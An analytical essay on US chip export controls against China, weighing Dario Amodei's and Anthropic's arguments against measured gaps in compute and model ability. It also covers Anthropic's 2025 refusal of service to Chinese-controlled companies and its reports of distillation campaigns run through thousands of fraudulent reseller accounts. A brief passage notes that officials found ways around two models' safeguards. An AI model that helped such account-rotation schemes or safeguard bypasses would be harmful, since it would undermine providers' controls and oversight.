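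Amodei and Pottinger wrote that the Ascend chips made by China's Huawei were well behind Nvidia's best. They said they knew of no significant cluster of Ascend chips outside China, and took this as a sign that Huawei could not meet demand at home. They also quoted the chief executive of ASML, who said that restrictions on chipmaking equipment would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West in making high-end chips. ASML loses sales when governments restrict its equipment, so he has some reason to stress the effect of the restrictions, though he also knows the machines better than almost anyone.

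The article cites a Chinese AI executive who had called the chip embargo his main obstacle. He was probably DeepSeek's chief executive, whom *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes as saying that the problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Three weeks later, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies. These statements seem to conflict on whether the controls were working, but both can be true if the controls take time to work. Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 until October 2023, and DeepSeek was still training on H800s at the end of 2024. In a footnote, Amodei predicts that the gap in computing power will "grow greatly" with the next generation of clusters.

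Amodei is less persuasive when he treats DeepSeek's mixture of chips as proof that the controls were working. DeepSeek reportedly had some H100s, which must have been smuggled, some H800s from before the 2023 ban, and some H20s, which were still legal. Amodei argues that if the controls had failed, DeepSeek would have had only H100s. But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so the chips it got before the ban were good enough to produce the model that caused the alarm.

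Amodei writes that he doesn't see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries, and that in interviews they come across as "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". But he objects that they answer to an authoritarian government that has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. He later said he would like them to come and work in America, for Anthropic or another company.

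### Why a critic of racing supports the controls

Amodei and Pottinger presented the controls to the incoming Trump administration as a way for America to stay ahead. They wrote that a lead in AI could "extend American military pre-eminence", and they welcomed plans to build data centres faster and cut burdensome regulation. They did not suggest that America might use its lead to slow down.

Amodei made that argument in February 2025, when Jordan Schneider of the podcast ChinaTalk asked him how people who had warned for years about racing could support export controls. He answered that a race is most dangerous when the two sides are level. Pausing is then too risky for either, because the technology has so much economic and military value. He thought opponents of safety laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed down. His solution was for America to get far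 enough ahead that it could slow down without losing.

Speeding up American AI development would also widen the lead, but it would leave less time to be careful. Amodei prefers export controls because they don't have that drawback, although he expected America to need some acceleration too. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He admitted that the plan "may be futile".

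Two years was also the largest lead he thought possible. About a week earlier, he had estimated that DeepSeek was only 7 to 10 months behind, and a six-month pause would have cut that to between one and four months. The true gap was probably a bit longer, because V3 was still somewhat worse than Sonnet. By his own figures, the controls had to more than double America's lead to provide the time he wanted.

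In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a year later, Amodei describes the extra time as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. By then, he regarded this as the only realistic way to slow AI down even slightly, because authoritarian countries would ignore a general halt and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. Limits on companies in democracies could be enforced, since a single law can bind all of them. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for a deliberate slowdown.

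That law is an essential part of the plan, since export controls don't oblige any American company to use its lead to work on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with one another, and each might use the extra time to build a stronger model. This gap in the argument came up at Davos in January 2026, when Amodei appeared on a panel with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei said he wished for Hassabis's slower timeline of five to ten years. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, suggested that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if America stopped selling them chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and that he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

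Neither Amodei nor Hassabis could bind OpenAI, Meta or xAI, so getting all the companies to act cautiously would take legislation. In the January essay, Amodei complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and modest regulation. If Congress adopted only chip controls, the United States might gain the lead without the caution that the lead was supposed to allow.

### The quarrel over the H200

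Anthropic kept pressing for stricter controls through 2025. In December, Tarun Chhabra, who leads its national security policy, told a Senate hearing that even the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. Chhabra (2025) said that if senators remembered one thing, it should be the importance of access to advanced chips. Six days later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200.

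In an interview at Davos the month after the decision, Amodei called selling the chips to China a big mistake and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He was criticising the business of Nvidia, which Semafor (2026) describes as a major investor in Anthropic. But he was also asking the government to keep chips from Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

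The comparison with nuclear weapons conveys how much is at stake, but chips, unlike warheads, have more than one purpose. A hospital could use an H200 to read scans. Amodei wants China to have benefits of that kind. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said an American company could rent a Chinese laboratory time on a powerful model to look for cancer drugs, and block requests about hydrogen bombs or nuclear submarines. The company would keep control of each use, which a seller can't do after shipping a chip. (Seven months later, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies.) Amodei was also less worried about Chinese companies renting chips in American data centres, because the US government could cut off their access at once, though he thought it would eventually have to stop any large-scale renting.

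Supporters of the sales argue that selling China chips keeps it dependent on American technology. The Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* adds that China pushed harder for self-sufficiency after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, which would mean the controls helped create the competitor they were meant to prevent.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said Nvidia's warning that lost sales would strengthen Huawei was "probably correct" over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He went further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, saying he would refuse to sell the chips even if powerful AI were much further away, because China is determined to build its own industry whatever America does. Beijing set targets for domestic chipmaking in 2015, long before the controls. That supports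 his view of China's intentions, but the controls may still have made it move faster. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2040, America could give up years of sales and also face a stronger Chinese chip industry.

Amodei also said at Davos that the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. Hassabis, in Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), said Chinese technology was only months behind. Both were probably right, since Amodei was talking about chips and Hassabis about AI. But the case for controls depends on turning the lead in chips into a lead in AI.

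He has kept making this demand since he began calling for a slowdown. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026), his September essay again asked for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment. China's foreign ministry replied that countries should cooperate on AI and avoid fear-mongering and confrontation.

### What evidence could prove the argument wrong

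| Premise | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ability depends heavily on compute, and new methods soon spread to everyone | Chinese developers keep matching the best American models with a small fraction of the compute |
| Developers reinvest what they save | Spending on chips falls as training gets cheaper |
| Powerful AI needs millions of chips and arrives by about 2030 | It takes far fewer chips, or arrives after China's chipmakers have caught up |
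| China can't get millions of chips despite the controls | Smugglers, foreign data centres, licensed sales or Huawei supply them |
| A lead in chips becomes a lead in AI models | America's advantage in compute grows, but Chinese models stay only months behind |
| Democracies use the lead to be careful | American developers spend no more time on safety than they would have without it |

Even if every other premise held, China could steal advanced models instead of training its own. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping the strongest models safe from theft by a government for as long as two years would be "quite challenging", though he thought it possible with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. China would still need chips to run millions of copies of a stolen model, so the controls would keep some of their value.

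Amodei's case for the controls includes predictions that could prove wrong. He said that America's advantage in computing power would grow greatly with the next generation of clusters, and that Chinese companies would soon find it harder to match American reasoning models. Without such predictions, supporters could defend the controls whatever happened, citing weak Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and strong ones as evidence that they are more urgent than ever. Amodei came close to the latter argument when he wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the policy more important.

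## Whether the chip controls have produced a lead

Nearly two years after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, America's lead in chips is large and seems to be growing. Its lead in models is much smaller. On most measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. Supporters and critics of the controls disagree about why the advantage in chips hasn't produced a longer lead in models.

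### The gap in chips

Anthropic relied on two estimates in its May 2026 paper. One is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It comes from a December 2025 study by Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire argues in the study that the controls should remain.

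McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. He chose generous figures, describing the first as double the highest public estimate. Even so, Huawei's share falls from about 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because he expects Nvidia to grow faster. For the share to halve in 2027 while Huawei doubles its output, Nvidia's total must grow at least fourfold that year. The 2 per cent figure therefore depends as much on Nvidia meeting its plans as on Huawei's difficulties.

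A newer estimate is consistent with his view of 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, calculate that Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia, with about 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. In the full report, Epoch AI attributes Huawei's chip shortage to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, which Washington put under export controls in December 2024. Huawei stays below 4 per cent even with stockpiled and smuggled memory, and could remain at around 1 per cent through 2028 with Chinese memory alone.

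The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher opinion of China's capacity to make the processors themselves. It estimates that SMIC, the main Chinese chipmaker, could produce tens of millions a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. That doesn't contradict Epoch AI, since a processor without fast memory is of little use for AI. If both are right, the controls on memory now limit Huawei more than the controls on processor manufacturing do.

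Nvidia disputes that the Chinese industry is struggling. A spokesperson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that China's ability to make competitive AI systems in quantity "is a fact", and pointed to Chinese models that run well on Chinese hardware. Nvidia wants permission to sell to China, which is easier to argue for if China already has a strong chipmaker of its own. The magazine adds that even by Nvidia's figures, Huawei's output would be far below Nvidia's.

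Huawei's output is also only part of what Chinese developers use. About 4 million AI chips were delivered in China in 2025, according to market figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. An estimated 2.2 million came from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia therefore shows how well China could do without imports, but not how much compute it has.

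Anthropic's other estimate comes closer to that question. Anthropic writes that America will have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightens its restrictions. It credits this to "one study", which it does not name, and states no assumption except the tighter restrictions. Congress had not adopted that policy by early December, so the figure is a forecast and does not describe the present gap.

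Beijing has also contributed to the gap, leaving Chinese developers with fewer good chips than American law would allow them. When President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, Beijing was already steering buyers toward Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that Beijing's apparent willingness to do without American hardware may reflect confidence in Huawei or be a bluff.

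### The gap in models

Researchers usually measure the gap in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index built for comparing models over time and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. The initial lag is the time between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026 and matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Nobody released a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

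On this index, Chinese developers have been catching up. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, including one based on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. On cybersecurity, there are estimates from Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

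| Ability | Open-weight models | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| General | The best from January to May 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | Several, up to September 2026 | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | Several, in September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |

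The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai. The lag AISI measured was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity has also narrowed on its tests.

Mozilla's figure shows how a difference in ability becomes a number of months. The best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months:

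lag = log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months ≈ 4.4 months

These numbers may understate how far open models lag, because developers can train on questions from published tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 tests, eight of them private, and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public tests but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The trend also depends on the test. The same paper finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, finds that it was largest in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months.

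Most of the studies also compare open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The comparison is still useful because the leading open models are Chinese, but China's best model may not be open. Anthropic notes that Chinese laboratories have begun keeping their best models to themselves. In April 2026, at least, that made little difference. A preview of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored about the same as Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 in results that Epoch AI published. American companies also hold back models, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be wider or narrower than the gap between their public ones.

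Kimi K3 was three months behind when it came out, but it shows how easily a strong release can make the gap look closed. Moonshot released it in July 2026, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. By September Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, had announced that open models had "caught up on capability and price". Four closed models still led one index, on which the best open model trailed the leader by three points but cost 60 per cent as much.

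Other models have seemed to close in on OpenAI's before. SemiAnalysis recalls that the French model Mixtral seemed to be catching up with GPT-4 at the end of 2023, until OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A year later, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 points against GPT-4o's 95.5, on a scale that sets the best results of the period at 100, but GPT-4o was seven months old by then.

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. None of the measured gaps is that long, including the one from private tests. This doesn't refute the hope, which depends on Washington closing loopholes that were still open in December 2026. Amodei's 2025 prediction that Chinese companies would soon struggle to match American reasoning models looks wrong so far. The short lead also leaves little room for his plan to use part of it for safety. If American companies had a three-month lead and paused for six months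 today, they would end up three months behind.

However, a lag measured in months can understate the gap in capability when progress speeds up. The average lag of four months that Epoch AI found in early 2026 corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If models improve twice as fast next year, a four-month lag will correspond to 16 points. The gap in capability matters more than the lag in time to attackers looking for security flaws and defenders trying to fix them.

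### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

Anthropic says the gap is small because Chinese developers get around the controls by obtaining restricted chips and training their models on the outputs of American ones. It believes that the controls work where they apply and that Washington should close the loopholes.

The evidence of smuggling is strong. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, counting cooling and its share of the server, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. At $20,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion to $20 billion.

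Amodei had argued that a country could hide $1 billion of smuggling but would struggle to hide $10 billion. If SemiAnalysis is right, he was correct that outsiders would notice, but too optimistic that this would stop the smuggling.

Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The export rules do not prevent this because they cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill before Congress, would extend the controls to remote access.

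Leakage on this scale would explain how Chinese developers find enough chips to train good models, but they still don't have all the compute they want. Anthropic writes that executives at leading Chinese laboratories still call the shortage of compute a chief constraint, and one executive at a large cloud company said supplying restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These executives have an interest in getting the controls lifted, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but they are also admitting a weakness to customers and investors.

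A shortage of chips can't fully explain the gap, because having plenty of chips does not guarantee a leading model. Amazon designs its own AI chips and can buy as many from Nvidia as it can afford. Its Ergo was the best open-weight model from an American company on 3 December, but by Raschka's measure it was about six months behind the leading closed models and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi, but effort and skill matter as well as chips.

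### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) offers an explanation much less favourable to the controls. American companies could improve their models by adding more chips, so they had little reason to use each chip efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't do that, so they looked for ways to train models with less computing power. On this account, the controls helped to produce the methods that let China keep up, and China will still have those methods when it eventually makes its own advanced chips.

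The argument rests largely on one company, DeepSeek, and depends on its reported costs being accurate. Those costs were roughly in line with the trend at the best American laboratories, as Amodei argued at the time. American companies also have a reason to save compute, since a company that spends $10 billion a year on chips gains a great deal from a method that doubles what those chips can do.

Anthropic replies that finding efficiency gains requires compute. Researchers have many ideas for improving training and run experiments to find out which ones work, so a developer with more chips can test more ideas. Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as AI models do more of the research, because running those models also takes chips.

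A simple model of research gives a sense of how much this might matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a Chinese laboratory had as many good researchers as an American one but an eleventh of the research compute, it would make discoveries about a third as fast, since (1/11)^0.45 is about 0.34. It would need about seven times as much research labour to catch up by hiring. To catch up through ingenuity, as Brookings suggests, it would have to get almost three times as much out of the same people and chips. The exponents are rough, but that would be a remarkably large gain for a chip shortage to produce.

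Some improvements are also hard to detect in small experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek used for V3. In his hypothetical figures, the design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might discard the idea. The large Chinese developers work at a much larger scale, since Epoch AI estimates that they used around 4 to 6 × 10^24 operations for several of their recent models.

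Anthropic's reply explains why China might discover fewer methods, but developers can also adopt methods that others discovered. Some laboratories publish their methods, researchers change jobs, and a competitor often learns a lot from seeing that something is possible. If a good idea takes four months to spread, a competent follower might stay about four months behind whether the leader has five times as many chips or ten. Amodei relied on this kind of spread in 2025, when he expected American laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's techniques.

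Epoch AI's figures for individual models suggest that Chinese developers use their chips efficiently. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, the nearly six months between the models account for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of nearly six could come from Moonshot's skill, copying or error. Copying could explain much of it, because if Moonshot used the answers of an American company's model, Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi wouldn't include the compute used for that model. Error could also explain much of it, since Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

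### Kaplan's figures on compute and algorithms

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

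If the estimates for other American developers are also too high, Chinese developers have a smaller efficiency advantage than Epoch AI's figures imply. For example, if GPT-5 took a quarter of the estimated compute, its ratio to Kimi K2.5 would fall from 11 to less than 3, which is close to the trend, and scarcity would explain little of it.

Kaplan's figures, however, complicate Anthropic's case for chip controls. In May the company had written that most gains in AI ability have historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true if better methods have become the main source of gains in recent years, but then an argument for controls based on the older pattern is out of date.

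The size of the training runs also complicates the claim that the controls have produced a lead. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, and 32,000 chips perform 10^26. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of that generation in January 2025. Amodei wrote at the time that powerful AI would take millions of chips. Export controls can't easily keep 32,000 away from a country as large as China.

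*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, treats the figures as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. That would take about 100,000 H100s running for 90 days, and China could still assemble that many chips if SemiAnalysis is right about smuggling.

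Some of the progress comes from training after a model has learned to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* finds something similar in open models. Among those whose base models predict text equally well, ability still rises about half as fast as among the best open models overall. A developer that can't afford a larger base model can therefore still make progress by improving how it trains the one it has.

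Kaplan's two claims are consistent if compute matters mainly for finding better methods and serving customers, and less for the final training run. Tadepalli's formula supports this view. Controls would then slow Chinese companies' search for better methods and limit how many copies of a model they could run, without stopping them from training a good one. That would give the United States an advantage, since Amodei's "country of geniuses" needs enough chips to run millions of copies at once, but the advantage would not show up in a comparison of the best models.

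### Findings that would separate the explanations

Reliable information about which chips Chinese developers use would help most in judging whether the controls have produced a lead. If Moonshot trained its latest Kimi model on smuggled or rented Blackwell chips, leakage explains a good part of its success. If it used Huawei chips, or Nvidia chips bought legally, tighter enforcement would have made little difference to that model.

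Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act. If the government enforces them, Chinese developers should find it harder to smuggle or rent restricted chips, which would help test whether leakage is the main reason the lag is not longer. If it is, the lag should grow over the next generation or two of models. The change would take time because chips already in China will keep working for years. The result would also be hard to interpret if American companies slowed down in the meantime, since that would shorten the lag even if the laws reduced leakage.

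If Chinese laboratories' models depend on copying answers from American ones, they should fall further behind when American companies block the accounts used to collect those answers, most of all on unfamiliar problems. The longer lag on private tests is consistent with copying, but models that had seen the public test questions in training would produce the same pattern. A Chinese model that was first to reach a new level of ability would be stronger evidence against copying, because there would be no better model to copy.

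To test the claim about efficiency, researchers need the training compute of Chinese and American models that were released at about the same time and perform about equally well. Kaplan has given an upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models, but not a figure for each. If the Chinese models used much less compute without relying on the outputs of American models, their developers are more efficient. But Brookings would be right about the cause only if those developers had found the new methods themselves, and had found them faster after the controls began to limit their access to chips.

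## The 2025 refusal of service to Chinese-controlled companies

Until September 2025, a Chinese technology group could buy access to Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. American chip rules did not cover the purchase because the subsidiary received a model's answers, not hardware. On 4 September, Anthropic chose to end these sales by refusing service to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate.

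### What the rule added

Anthropic's terms already barred the use of Claude in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Businesses could use it only in supported countries, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* limited individuals to the same countries. But the restriction was based on a customer's location, and many Chinese companies have subsidiaries in supported countries. The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were helping their parent companies get around controls and acquire American technology.

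Anthropic's announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), added an ownership test. Anthropic now refuses service to any company or organisation whose owners control it from a place where Claude is unavailable, including any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The *Financial Times* said the rule might affect groups including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

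The refusal depends on who owns a company, not on the nationality of its staff. It stops a German engineer at a European subsidiary of Alibaba from using Claude at work, but not a Chinese engineer at a German carmaker.

### Three ownership cases

If a group headquartered in China owns all of a company in Singapore, Anthropic refuses to serve the company because of that ownership, even if the company pays its taxes in Singapore and hires only Singaporeans.

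A French software firm in which a Chinese group holds 45 per cent is below the 50 per cent threshold, but the word "includes" means that Anthropic can also refuse other companies that China controls. The Chinese group probably can't control the firm if one French family owns the remaining 55 per cent, but 45 per cent is usually enough to choose the board if the other shares belong to thousands of small shareholders who rarely vote. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how it would judge control below 50 per cent, so the firm can't be sure whether it would be refused service.

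In the last case, a Chinese group owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Vietnam. There are two ways to count the group's indirect stake in the Vietnamese firm:

- Multiply the stakes: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36 per cent, which is below the limit.
- Check each link: 60 per cent is a majority both times, so the whole chain counts as majority-owned.

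The US Treasury checks each link in the ownership chain when it applies sanctions to companies that a sanctioned person owns. Anthropic wrote "directly or indirectly" but didn't specify how to count indirect ownership. It would probably refuse the Vietnamese firm anyway, because the Chinese group controls the holding company, which controls the firm.

The numerical test also covers only ownership by companies. If an entrepreneur moved from Beijing to Singapore and personally owned all of a new firm, the firm would pass, and Anthropic would again have to judge whether it was controlled from China.

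Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, and allow Anthropic to suspend an account that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules. These terms work well enough if the customer is honest about its shareholders.

### The reasons and the cost

Anthropic's first reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of their employees' wishes. Customers don't have Claude's weights, so the Chinese state could demand from them only their own data, Claude's answers and anything they had built with Claude. The danger depends mostly on what customers build. Anthropic feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to develop applications for the Chinese military and intelligence services.

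Anthropic also feared that Chinese-controlled companies would distil Claude and use the results to compete worldwide with "trusted" companies from the United States and allied countries. Anthropic is one of those "trusted" companies, so its commercial interest and its security argument both support refusing service.

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would reduce the company's revenue by an amount in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $5 billion a year, so an annual loss of $250 million would have been 5 per cent of it. The company could afford that because it had just raised $13 billion from investors. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who had worked in China for 15 years, expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest because the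 affected companies were already choosing Chinese models. He called the rule the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

Beijing's first reaction was restrained. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he didn't know the details but that China opposed politicising trade and technology, according to *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

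### How it differs from a chip control

Anthropic's rule binds only Anthropic and its customers, unlike an export control, which binds every American seller and can be a crime to break. A subsidiary that Anthropic turned away could try another American developer. Anthropic could also drop the rule by changing its terms, normally with 30 days' notice.

Anthropic's policy also differs from chip controls in that it restricts the use of a finished model rather than the means of building one. This is easier to enforce in one respect, because Anthropic can close an account at any time. But a company that wants help with programming can switch to Alibaba's Qwen the same day, while a company that wants to train a frontier model can't easily replace 50,000 Nvidia chips.

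Distillation blurs the difference, because it uses one model to build another. Anthropic's terms give customers ownership of Claude's answers but forbid them to train competing models without its approval. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation and that Anthropic was asking the government to step in.

The government can restrict access to a model. That same month, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Customers in allied countries also lost access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 abroad on 1 July.

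### Copying through false accounts

Five months after it adopted the ownership rule, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of evading it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to senators, described in a Reuters report carried by Euronext. In September, it reported campaigns by seven laboratories since February. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) collects most of the September figures.

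| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Anthropic's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | September 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | September 2026 |
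| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | September 2026 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | September 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | September 2026 |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The June figure averages about 640,000 exchanges a day and the September figure 1.6 million. Alibaba may have sped up, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising its traffic.

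The laboratories usually reached Claude through resellers. A reseller opens thousands of accounts under false names, pays with stolen or virtual cards, and spreads its customers' requests across the accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary use. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon moved to another pool.

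A single request often looks harmless, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Tens of thousands of variations arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a campaign. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

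According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot also passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fake accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. One Kimi user, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic had adopted the ownership rule partly to prevent such uses of Claude.

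Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account details and other companies' observations. In Moonshot's case, details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic holds the underlying records, so outsiders can't check most of it. None of the three laboratories it accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

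### Washington's accusation and Beijing's reply

In a memorandum to federal departments on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract the abilities of American models (ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He said this let them release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

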